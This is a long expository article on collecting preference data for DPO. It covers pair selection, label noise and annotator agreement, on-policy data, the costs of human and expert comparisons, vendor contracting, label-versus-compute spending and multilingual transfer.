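| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Better chosen responses raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected ones moved it by less than 3. In another test, which kept the chosen responses identical, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Some contrast is essential, because if the two distributions are the same, the ratio in the formula is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. Once the contrast is clear, making the rejected response worse helps little.

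This seems to conflict with the original DPO paper's finding that imitating only the chosen summaries helped little. When Pan and colleagues trained on only their best responses, SFT alone reached 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from DPO that paired those responses with new ones from the model itself. This is probably because their best responses were much better than what the model could write, so copying them already helped a lot. When both responses are near the model's own level, the model gains less from copying the better one, and the contrast between them matters more.

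The experiment used one model and measured response quality with a reward model. If that reward model and the benchmark's judge have similar biases, the effect of the chosen response may look larger than it would if people judged the results. Still, a group that pays for comparisons has reason to consider where its candidate responses come from, because a labeller charges the same to choose between two poor answers as between two good ones.

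Having people choose from more responses improves the chosen one but takes more work. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03. Finding the best of four takes at least three comparisons instead of one.

### Prompts that produce different responses

Some prompts give labellers little to choose between. If a model answers "Are you an AI assistant?" five times, the answers will be nearly the same. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this with a quantity they call *preference variance*:

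$$\text{PVar}(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big]$$

The variance measures how much $p$, the probability that the first of two responses wins, varies across pairs drawn from the model. The average of $p$ is always one half, because swapping the two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$. The variance therefore lies between 0, when both responses in every pair are equally likely to win, and 0.25, when every pair has a certain winner. The team generates five responses per prompt and computes the probabilities with an existing reward model.

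Suppose half of the library notices a model writes are short and half are long, and notices of the same kind score equally. The preference variance is about 0.073 if the short ones score 2 points higher than the long ones, but only about 0.0012 if they score 0.2 points higher.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, so this bound falls slowly as the variance falls. The second library prompt has about a sixtieth of the variance of the first, but its bound is still about a quarter as large. A large bound also doesn't guarantee a large step, or a step in a useful direction.

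A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses the preferences implied by the model's own log-ratios, which are all zero when DPO begins. Every prompt then has zero preference variance, yet the first labelled pairs still change the model. A second theorem includes the outside reward model, but it adds error terms that can easily exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance. The theory is best treated as motivation for the method, and the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

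In those experiments, the team trained Llama and Mistral models on half the prompts in a dataset, choosing the half with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The high-variance half beat the random one in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also beat a common method of picking the prompts with the largest gap in reward between any two responses.

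Llama reached 34.3% after training on pairs from the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, compared with 32.5% after training on the full set and 24.8% before any DPO. Without the correction for length, the lead over the full set shrinks to 0.6 points. The benchmark has only about 800 prompts, so differences this small could be chance. It is safer to conclude that some 6,000 selected prompts did about as well as all 60,000. The main comparison doesn't include a random 10% of prompts, which might also have done well, given how quickly the returns from more data diminish.

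Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this test as human annotations, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so the experiment didn't measure a saving in human work. The selection also needed preference data to train the reward model. Preference variance is still appealing in practice because a group can compute it before anyone labels a pair, which makes it a candidate for active selection.

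### The same pair, a different model

Zhang and colleagues argue that no pair is good or bad in itself, because its value depends on the model in training. Their measure is the *influence* of a pair, the degree to which a training step on it would also reduce the loss on a held-out set of pairs. They approximate it by multiplying two gradients:

$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{held-out}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

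where $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$. The product is large and positive when the two gradients point in the same direction.

The team computed the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third. With the lowest third, the models got worse at ordering new pairs. With the highest third, the loss on new pairs fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. The researchers attribute this to the held-out labels being subjective too, so training on pairs that match them extremely well may fit the models to the labels' quirks.

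Computing exact influence took ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters, so the researchers replaced it with two scores that together took five minutes. One is the pair's current DPO margin. The other is the difference between the current model's loss on the pair and the loss of a second model trained on the held-out data. They kept pairs with middling values on both scores. Requiring a middling margin excludes pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence, and pairs that it confidently ranks in the opposite order to the label. Some of the latter are probably labelling mistakes.

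The sets of comparisons selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than across families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which don't depend on the model being trained, had mixed effects. On one benchmark, it raised Llama's win rate from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen's from 62% to 52%. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so these figures suggest but don't prove that a comparison's usefulness depends on the model.

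The method can't directly reduce annotation costs, because it needs labels on all the pairs before it can discard any, and it sets aside a fifth of them as held-out data. It is more useful to a group that already has a published dataset and wants to select the pairs that suit its own model.

### The price of label noise

Even a well-chosen pair is worth little if the label is wrong. To estimate the cost of errors, suppose that every pair has one correct label and that each annotator gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) also assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset. Nobody observes $\varepsilon$ directly, but it determines how often two annotators agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of agreement is

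$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 2A - 1$$

Now count a label as +1 if it favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. Errors multiply the average label by $1-2\varepsilon$. For a weak preference they leave the random scatter almost unchanged. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by about

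$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

At 50% agreement the labels are coin tosses, and no number of them is enough.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its early assistant, reports agreement of about 63%. Under these assumptions, about one label in four was wrong, so a developer would need about 3.8 times as many labels as with error-free annotators. For example, detecting a 60–40 preference would take about 750 comparisons instead of 190.

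Clearer tasks improve agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a team that gave its labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

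| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate | Labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, overall verdict (*Safe RLHF*) | 61.7% | 26% | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 25% | 3.8 |
| Crowdworkers, safety only (*Safe RLHF*) | 66.5% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Crowdworkers, helpfulness only (*Safe RLHF*) | 69.0% | 19% | 2.6 |
| InstructGPT's labellers | 72.6% | 16% | 2.2 |
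| Researchers and closely supervised labellers | 77% | 13% | 1.9 |

The Anthropic figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not have been equally accurate. The multiplier of 3.8 is correct only if they were. If the researchers never made mistakes, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time, and the multiplier would be almost 15.

Under the same assumptions, a fixed number of labels should provide more information if each goes to a different pair. At 63% agreement, one label carries 0.26 of the information in a clean label, so labelling three pairs once each provides 0.78. If three people instead label the same pair and the majority decides, the result is wrong 15% of the time and provides only 0.49. Recording how the votes split raises this to about 0.53.

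Anthropic took a similar approach. According to a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Repeated labels are still worth buying for a test set, for measuring how often annotators agree, or when good prompts are scarce.

Labelling errors may harm DPO more than the formula implies. DPO treats a mislabelled pair like one the model ranks wrongly, so the pair's gradient weight rises above one half as the model learns the true preference. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found plain DPO highly sensitive to this. The performance of versions that correct for a known error rate declined more slowly, but still noticeably.

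### Disagreement and shared bias

In real data, annotators make more errors on pairs that are harder to judge. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. Its loss ignores a pair when this probability is one half and can reverse the label when it is higher. Reversing a label is right only if the annotator made a mistake, but people also disagree because they want different things.

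Suppose 60% of readers prefer short library notices and 40% prefer long ones, and everyone reports their preference accurately. Two readers chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. The formula would then imply an error rate of 40% and a need for 25 times as many labels, although nobody made a mistake. More labels would measure the split more precisely but would not reduce the disagreement.

DPO can turn such a split into near-unanimity. Fitting a 60–40 preference exactly requires a scaled margin of about 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios must differ by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of a short notice over a long one by almost 58. A model that initially wrote both kinds equally often would then write long ones less than 2% of the time. This is a useful correction if the 40% of labels favoring long notices were mistakes, but if they came from readers with a different taste, training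 has nearly removed what those readers wanted.

Value-laden questions can produce very low agreement. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers judged how well 900 assistant responses supported the user's agency. On average, a worker's scores had an agreement of 0.32 with the mean score of the other workers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, since the researchers point to the workers' limited knowledge and time. Agreement figures alone can't separate carelessness from a difference in values, but asking annotators for a reason, or repeating the question later, gives a better idea of which it is.

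Shared biases cause the opposite problem, because they raise agreement. Labellers who always pick the longer response agree 100% of the time, so their labels count as perfect under the formula. Collecting more of them would only strengthen the model's preference for longer responses. The same happens when labellers can't check a claim and go by how confident it sounds.

Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct. A developer can check how often the longer response wins, and include pairs of equal length so that the labels reflect something other than length. The developer can also check for bias by planting a few pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or more confident.

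### Fresh pairs and stale ones

Pairs can also become less useful as the model changes. A model might learn from its first batch of comparisons to write short notices. It then needs comparisons between short notices, but the old pairs only compare short notices with long ones. *Online DPO* avoids this by generating new pairs throughout training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the next preference pair.

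*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this helps. As the model improves, its responses come closer to those of the ideal model, so comparisons between its own responses become more informative. In this analysis, a learner limited to pairs from the initial model needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. If the learner draws a new batch after every update, the number grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

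The proof assumes fixed features, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and access to labels after every update. The last condition is easy to meet with a judge model but awkward with people. The paper also proposes a more carefully designed way of choosing responses that needs only two rounds, which would be easier for human labellers.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's existing responses or each model's own. One automatic preference model labelled all the pairs, so the labels followed the same standard. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

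| Model | Before (%) | After DPO on existing responses (%) | After DPO on its own responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT version | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on existing responses | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |

On-policy pairs, which are made from the model's own responses, improved Llama three times as much as existing pairs did. They improved Zephyr less than half as much as existing pairs did, and made Phi-2 slightly worse. But after one round of training on the existing pairs, Zephyr also gained far more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and then high-quality responses close to its own. This fits the finding about chosen responses, since the better of two responses from a weak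 model may still be poor.

The most useful kind of comparison also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025) found in *SIMPLEMIX* that on-policy pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, while pairs from other models worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A simple mixture of both did better than either alone.

*AIR* (2025) tested ways of mixing on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained, with responses from other models. Pairing one of each worked best, beating pairs made entirely of outside responses by 1.4 points and entirely on-policy pairs by 2.6. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

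It therefore makes sense for a small group to first train a weak model on good responses from elsewhere, and to pay for preference labels once the model's own responses are worth comparing. It also makes sense to buy those labels in several batches. Lambert notes that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and warns that data a team can't use promptly often become outdated.

A group that switches models can reuse its prompts and any chosen responses that are better than what the new model writes. It can use those responses as demonstrations, or pair each one with a fresh attempt by the new model as the rejected response. Someone should check a sample of these pairs first, because training on them will make the new model worse if it already writes better answers than the old chosen ones.

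## Why are human comparisons expensive?

A comparison takes a person from a few seconds to several minutes, so the wage for each one is often less than a dollar. The buyer also pays for prompts, instructions, an intermediary's fee, quality checks and unusable labels. A group that changes models may have to pay for much of this again, because its old response pairs become less useful.

### What goes into the price

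Someone first has to supply the prompts. Annotators often write them, so they are paid for writing as well as judging. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 3,603 people in five countries talked to a model about something related to their values and labelled which of its answers they preferred.

The responses cost very little to generate. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to write more than 100,000 short conversations, each ending in two candidate responses. They estimated the cost to be about $16 at commercial rates.

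Most of the labour goes into reading and judging. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives timings for 21 people who each judged 100 items from each of two datasets. Choosing took about 56 seconds per item, excluding long pauses, and explaining their reasons took roughly another five minutes. Long answers to difficult questions take more time to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to pick the better of two responses. Marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds, probably because they had already read both responses closely.

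Hourly pay varies even more than time. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least twice the local average. The vendor for *Cultivating Pluralism* set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. One minute of work at $7 an hour costs 12 cents, while seven minutes at $90 an hour costs $10.50.

The platform or vendor then adds its fee. Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, added 40% to workers' pay in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024). Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, added a third in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026).

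Specialised vendors seem to keep somewhat more. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, pays contractors 60 to 70% of its gross revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that the contractor's share was about 70% in Mercor's first deal, although that client was hiring a software developer. At these shares, the client pays $1.43 to $1.67 for every dollar a worker receives.

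Preparation can take up a large part of a small budget. In the Prolific study, paid annotators labelled short TikTok comments for hate speech, a simpler task than comparing two responses. Even so, they did a 20-minute test and a one-hour pilot before the three hours of main labelling. With the platform's fee included, the main round accounted for only 52% of the bill.

Managing annotators also takes staff time. Anthropic gave its priority tasks to a group of about 30 regular workers, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company messaged them daily, raised rates for slower tasks and often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems. Published prices per label rarely include the salaries of the staff who do this work.

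Quality checks are necessary partly because people who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to hurry. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes paying people to provoke an AI assistant into saying harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. Some workers kept reusing one template, which asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. This let them produce many attacks with little effort, but it made the data repetitive.

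Honest labels can also be unusable because they are ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people, two of whom had a graduate degree in the relevant field, judged each pair. About 26% of the judgements were ties, which the paper left out of training. At that rate, a buyer has to pay for about 136 judgements to get 100 that express a preference.

A simple formula combines these costs:

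$$c = \frac{k\,t\,w}{s\,u} + \frac{F}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one usable pair, $k$ is the number of people who judge each pair, $t$ is the hours each person takes per pair, and $w$ is their hourly pay. $s$ is the share of the client's money that goes to the workers, and $u$ is the share of pairs that pass the checks. $F$ is the total of fixed costs, such as guidelines and pilots, which is spread over $n$ usable pairs.

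As an invented example, suppose a library pays people $18 an hour to compare pairs of notices, and each comparison takes two minutes. One judgement then costs 60 cents in wages. With three people judging each pair, wages come to $1.80, and a platform fee of a third raises this to $2.40. If one pair in five fails the checks, each usable pair costs $3.00. Guidelines and a pilot costing $2,000 would add 20 cents per pair to a set of 10,000, for a total of $3.20, but $2 per pair to a set of 1,000, for a total of $5.

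### Buying from a vendor

Large developers usually buy preference data from specialised companies. Lambert describes the process in some detail, partly from his own experience.

The developer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors can organise only so many annotators at a time, and they tend to favour large budgets and well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Their default terms often forbid the client to publish what it makes with the data, so the contract needs careful reading. Lambert says some vendors delivered what they had promised only after clients threatened legal or financial action.

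The client and vendor then agree on dates and on instructions, which are long documents that set priorities and cover difficult cases. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and clients must book work in popular areas such as coding well in advance. If the client's model is late, the client may not be able to postpone the labelling.

By the time collection starts, the client needs a running model to produce responses and a training pipeline that can take in labels as soon as they arrive. Otherwise the client can't tell the vendor what to change while there is still time.

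The data arrive in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract lasts about six weeks and costs about $500,000. During the first weeks, the client and the vendor work out what good labels look like, and the client should expect to throw out a larger share of these batches. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model, but the deliveries continue even if the model isn't improving.

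In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an earlier essay from his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes his Hugging Face team's first attempt to use human preferences. The team's evaluation scores barely moved, and in the last weeks it was still paying for comparisons between responses from models it had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the work.

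In his textbook, Lambert says one human preference costs around $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $10 each, $500,000 would buy 50,000 comparisons, more than the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. A group that needs a few thousand pairs for a narrow task doesn't need a $500,000 contract.

Such a group can hire annotators directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At that rate, labelling 10,000 pairs would take between three and five weeks. Hiring directly avoids the vendor's margin, but the group has to recruit, train and supervise the annotators itself.

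### Where the published prices come from

Research papers often use $0.67 as the price of a human comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated this figure to compare the cost of human and model labels. At the time, Google Cloud's annotation service charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of classification work, with 50 words per unit. The paper used the midpoint, about 11 cents per 50 words. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries averaged 304 words in total, so one comparison came to $0.67.

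Raghavendra and colleagues later described this figure as the team's actual cost for the comparisons, but it is an estimate from a price list. Lee and colleagues point out that it excludes the cost of training annotators and doesn't account for experts.

The estimate is plausible for short texts. At 250 words a minute, a common figure for reading on a screen, 304 words take about 73 seconds. Paying $0.67 for that time works out to about $33 an hour, which is enough to cover a modest wage, a fee and some time to think. Longer texts would cost more: at the same rate per word, a 100-word prompt with two 400-word responses would cost $1.97.

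Banerjee and colleagues derived the other common figure, $1.30, less directly, from a statement by Ganguli and colleagues that their crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000. The Ganguli paper reports about 39,000 attacks, and the public dataset has roughly 45,000. Dividing $60,000 by these counts gives about $1.30 to $1.55 per attack, and Banerjee and colleagues chose the low end.

Each item in that dataset is a whole conversation in which a worker tried to make the assistant misbehave and then rated how well the attempt succeeded. Writing an attack takes longer than choosing between two finished responses, so $1.30 may be too high for a plain comparison. It may also be too low, because the original total was a minimum, the pay dates from 2021 and 2022, and the figure covers only the workers' labour. Banerjee and colleagues present $1.30 as what each item in a similar dataset might cost to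 commission, and they also tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60.

| Source | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–$0.70 | One labelled pair, as estimated by the team |
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | Reading 304 words, at Google Cloud's list price |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | One pair labelled by three people |
| Banerjee and colleagues | About $1.30 | One red-teaming conversation, labour only |
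| Lambert | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | Human preference data in 2026 |

Three people labelled each pair in *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese study, so its price works out at only about 30 cents per judgement. A price per pair can therefore be three or more times the price per judgement, and it isn't always clear which one a paper reports.

A reasonable starting assumption is about $0.70 to $1.30 per judgement for short, general text in a widely spoken language. The evidence for this range is thin. It consists of a list price, a proxy from another task and a few estimates by teams that had their own reasons for collecting data.

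### What experts charge

Ordinary annotators can judge which of two library notices is clearer, but comparing the safety of two treatment plans takes a medical professional. Developers have to pay these professionals rates that compete with what they could earn elsewhere.

Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians to train AI and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September 2026 Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Average pay on the platform is $111 an hour. The industry average for AI trainers is $31, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites.

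Individual listings suggest that the top of the physicians' range is unusual. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a standing advertisement for physicians, offers $115 to $150 an hour. Mercor's broader *Medical Expert* listing, which also covers nurses and pharmacists, offers $60 to $180. Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offered up to $120.

These rates are high because few people qualify and those who do have well-paid alternatives. The physicians' listing calls for board certification, an active licence and current or recent clinical practice. One doctor in the Dagens PS report says his hourly rate matches his pay as a physician. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has a commercial interest in describing them as scarce.

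Besides choosing between responses, Mercor's experts also write clinical cases with reference answers, grade a model's reasoning and explain where a textbook recommendation would be wrong for a particular patient. A comparison alone would take less time, but a doctor who has read two treatment plans closely enough to choose between them has already done much of the work needed to explain the choice, so asking for the explanation as well may be worth the extra cost.

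Workers can receive less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a firm that was recruiting people to label data in Swedish for €26 an hour or more. On LinkedIn, workers described earning as little as €3.

### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

Ten thousand comparisons are at the upper end of what a narrow task is likely to need. At $0.67 each they cost $6,700, and at $1.30 they cost $13,000.

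No published price per comparison is available for physicians, so this estimate uses an hourly rate and a guess about time. If each comparison takes five minutes, 10,000 comparisons would take one doctor 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. At $110 to $250 an hour, that would cost about $92,000 to $208,000.

| Who labels | Cost of one comparison | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General annotators, at a list price | $0.67 | $6,700 |
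| General annotators, at the red-teaming proxy | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| Physicians, five minutes each, pay only | $9.17–$20.83 | $92,000–$208,000 |
| Physicians, including a vendor that keeps 30–40% | $13.10–$34.72 | $131,000–$347,000 |

The physicians' total depends heavily on the assumption that each comparison takes five minutes. If they needed seven minutes, as the annotators with the long responses did, their pay would rise to between $128,000 and $291,000. If the responses were short enough to judge in 56 seconds, it would fall to between $17,000 and $39,000. A group with expert labellers can therefore save a lot of money by having the model write shorter responses, as long as these still contain what the expert needs to judge them.

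All the totals are calculated with one judgement per pair and no discards. Three judgements per pair would raise the $13,000 to $39,000, which is another reason for a small group to label most training pairs only once.

Testing the model also costs money. Detecting a 55–45 advantage takes about 780 comparisons, which would cost about $1,000 at $1.30 each. Physicians who spend five minutes on each comparison would have to be paid $7,000 to $16,000 for the same test. A group that spends its whole budget on training pairs will have no money left to test whether they helped.

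### Labels and computing

Raghavendra and colleagues also recorded their training costs. Supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 maths examples with LoRA took about an hour on a graphics card rented at $1.75 an hour. (They put this at $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175.) DPO takes two to three times as long per example, so a comparable DPO run would cost about $3.50 to $5.25.

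Even at $0.67 each, 10,000 human comparisons cost $6,700, more than 1,000 times as much as the computing for one DPO run. A hundred runs to find good settings would still cost less than a tenth as much as the labels. The engineer's time costs more than the graphics card, but the group has to pay for that time however it gets its labels.

A group that runs very many experiments can spend as much on computing as on human comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 hours of graphics-card time for their whole study. At $1.75 an hour, this would cost about $17,000, more than the $13,000 for 10,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each. That hourly price is for a different model of card from theirs, so the actual cost may have been lower.

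Labels may also cost more than computing at the largest developers, but this is harder to establish. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. They compared the total with the computing costs of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

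The revenue figure covers much more than comparisons. Lambert's essay in Interconnects lists instructions, preferences and evaluations as the three main things that people supply to language model developers. Scale AI also had a subsidiary for labelling images. If preference data made up less than about a third of the revenue, it cost less than the computing, even by Zhu and Kang's numbers. The revenue also came from all the labelling companies' customers, while the computing costs cover only a short list of models.

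The computing figure, however, understates what developers spend. It covers only the final training runs, and Zhu and Kang say that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building the infrastructure. If the final runs accounted for less than a third of all spending on computing, the ratio would again fall below one. In an essay also written after Llama 3.1, Lambert takes the opposite view and suggests that human data could still look cheap next to the cost of graphics cards.

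Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million. Total costs can hardly have grown that much, since Mercor's rise added only about $99 million, while Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which one tiny firm can outweigh a very large one.

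Zhu and Kang support their case with two models whose training costs are public. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples, and SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of computing and about 600 samples. They assume that a human label for each sample would cost $100, so the data would cost 28 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. They note that the data would still cost more than the computing at $10 a label.

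Neither model was trained on comparisons, and the $100 figure is a guess about demanding expert work. These cases are more useful for finding the price per label at which labeling would cost as much as computing. That price is about $3.60 for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. For 10,000 comparisons and a single DPO run with LoRA, it is about a twentieth of a cent, which pays for roughly a quarter of a second of work at $7 an hour.

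## Who cannot afford the data, and what follows?

At $0.67 to $1.30 a judgement, 5,000 comparisons of short, general English text cost between $3,350 and $6,500. Many small companies and university groups can afford that for a narrow task. The costs are too high for groups that want a general assistant, and for groups whose comparisons only a few people can make because the work requires speakers of a small language or members of a particular profession.

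### Small companies and universities

HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's dataset for general assistants, took more than 120,000 judgements. Reproducing it at the same prices would cost roughly $80,000 to $160,000. The real cost would probably be higher, since about a third of the pairs concern code, science or mathematics and need better-paid annotators.

If $500,000 counts as a smaller contract, no vendor will prioritise a start-up with $20,000 to spend. Vendors' default terms also forbid clients to publish what they make with the data, which defeats the purpose of most academic projects. Lambert thinks few organisations have the staff and experience to make full use of human preference data. He says many new teams skip it and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

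Newcomers also have no complete example to copy. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some large human datasets are public, including NVIDIA's, but a new team can't follow one project from the annotators' instructions to the finished model, so it is likely to repeat mistakes that others have already made.

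### Languages with few annotators and weak judges

In smaller languages, a group may have the money for annotation but not find enough annotators. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built models for five countries and used Prolific to look for local people to judge the answers. Prolific had enough participants in India, Brazil and Japan but not in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so the models for those two countries had no human test.

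Prompts and good answers are scarce too. Developers often machine-translate English ones, but translated text tends to read slightly unnaturally. This fault is known as *translationese*, and a model trained to imitate the text picks it up.

The cheap alternative is AI feedback, which depends on a judge model that is competent in the language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages for consistency across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was particularly poor in languages with little training data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it, but combining several judges helped.

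Researchers seldom take that precaution. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judge models for several languages at once or for languages with little data. Most relied on a single judge, and only one paper combined verdicts from several. The review also found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much. A group working in a small language can therefore get labels that look as tidy as English ones but are much less reliable, and have no easy way to notice.

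### When preferences carry over from English

Most of these shortages would matter less if preferences learned in English transferred to other languages. There is some reason to expect this, since a preference for clear answers hardly depends on the language.

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this with two multilingual models, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3 billion). They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had each model write 64 responses to every prompt. They scored the responses with a reward model trained only on English preferences, so nobody labelled comparisons in the other six languages. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one.

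The reward model only had to put Danish answers to the same prompt in roughly the right order. If it scored every Danish answer two points too low, the error would be the same for both responses in a pair and would cancel, as the uncomputable term does in the derivation of DPO. The reward model could rank Danish answers because it was built on a base model that could already handle many languages.

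DPO on all the languages together changed EuroLLM's scores on a set of language and knowledge tests by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, while SFT on the translated answers lowered them by 3.8 to 9.9 points. The gains from DPO were clearer in open-ended answers. With one judge model, EuroLLM beat its earlier version 54 to 58% of the time, depending on the language, and Tiny Aya did so 56 to 66% of the time. With a second judge, the margins shrank, and Tiny Aya lost narrowly in Danish and English. Training on responses from other models, rather than on-policy data, reduced the gains.

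A second experiment, which used weaker models and more distant languages, had mixed results. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a version of GPT-5 to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They trained three models on the English and translated pairs together, using SFT and DPO. They also tried their own method, which ranks four responses to each prompt in this order: chosen in the target language, chosen in English, rejected in the target language, and rejected in English.

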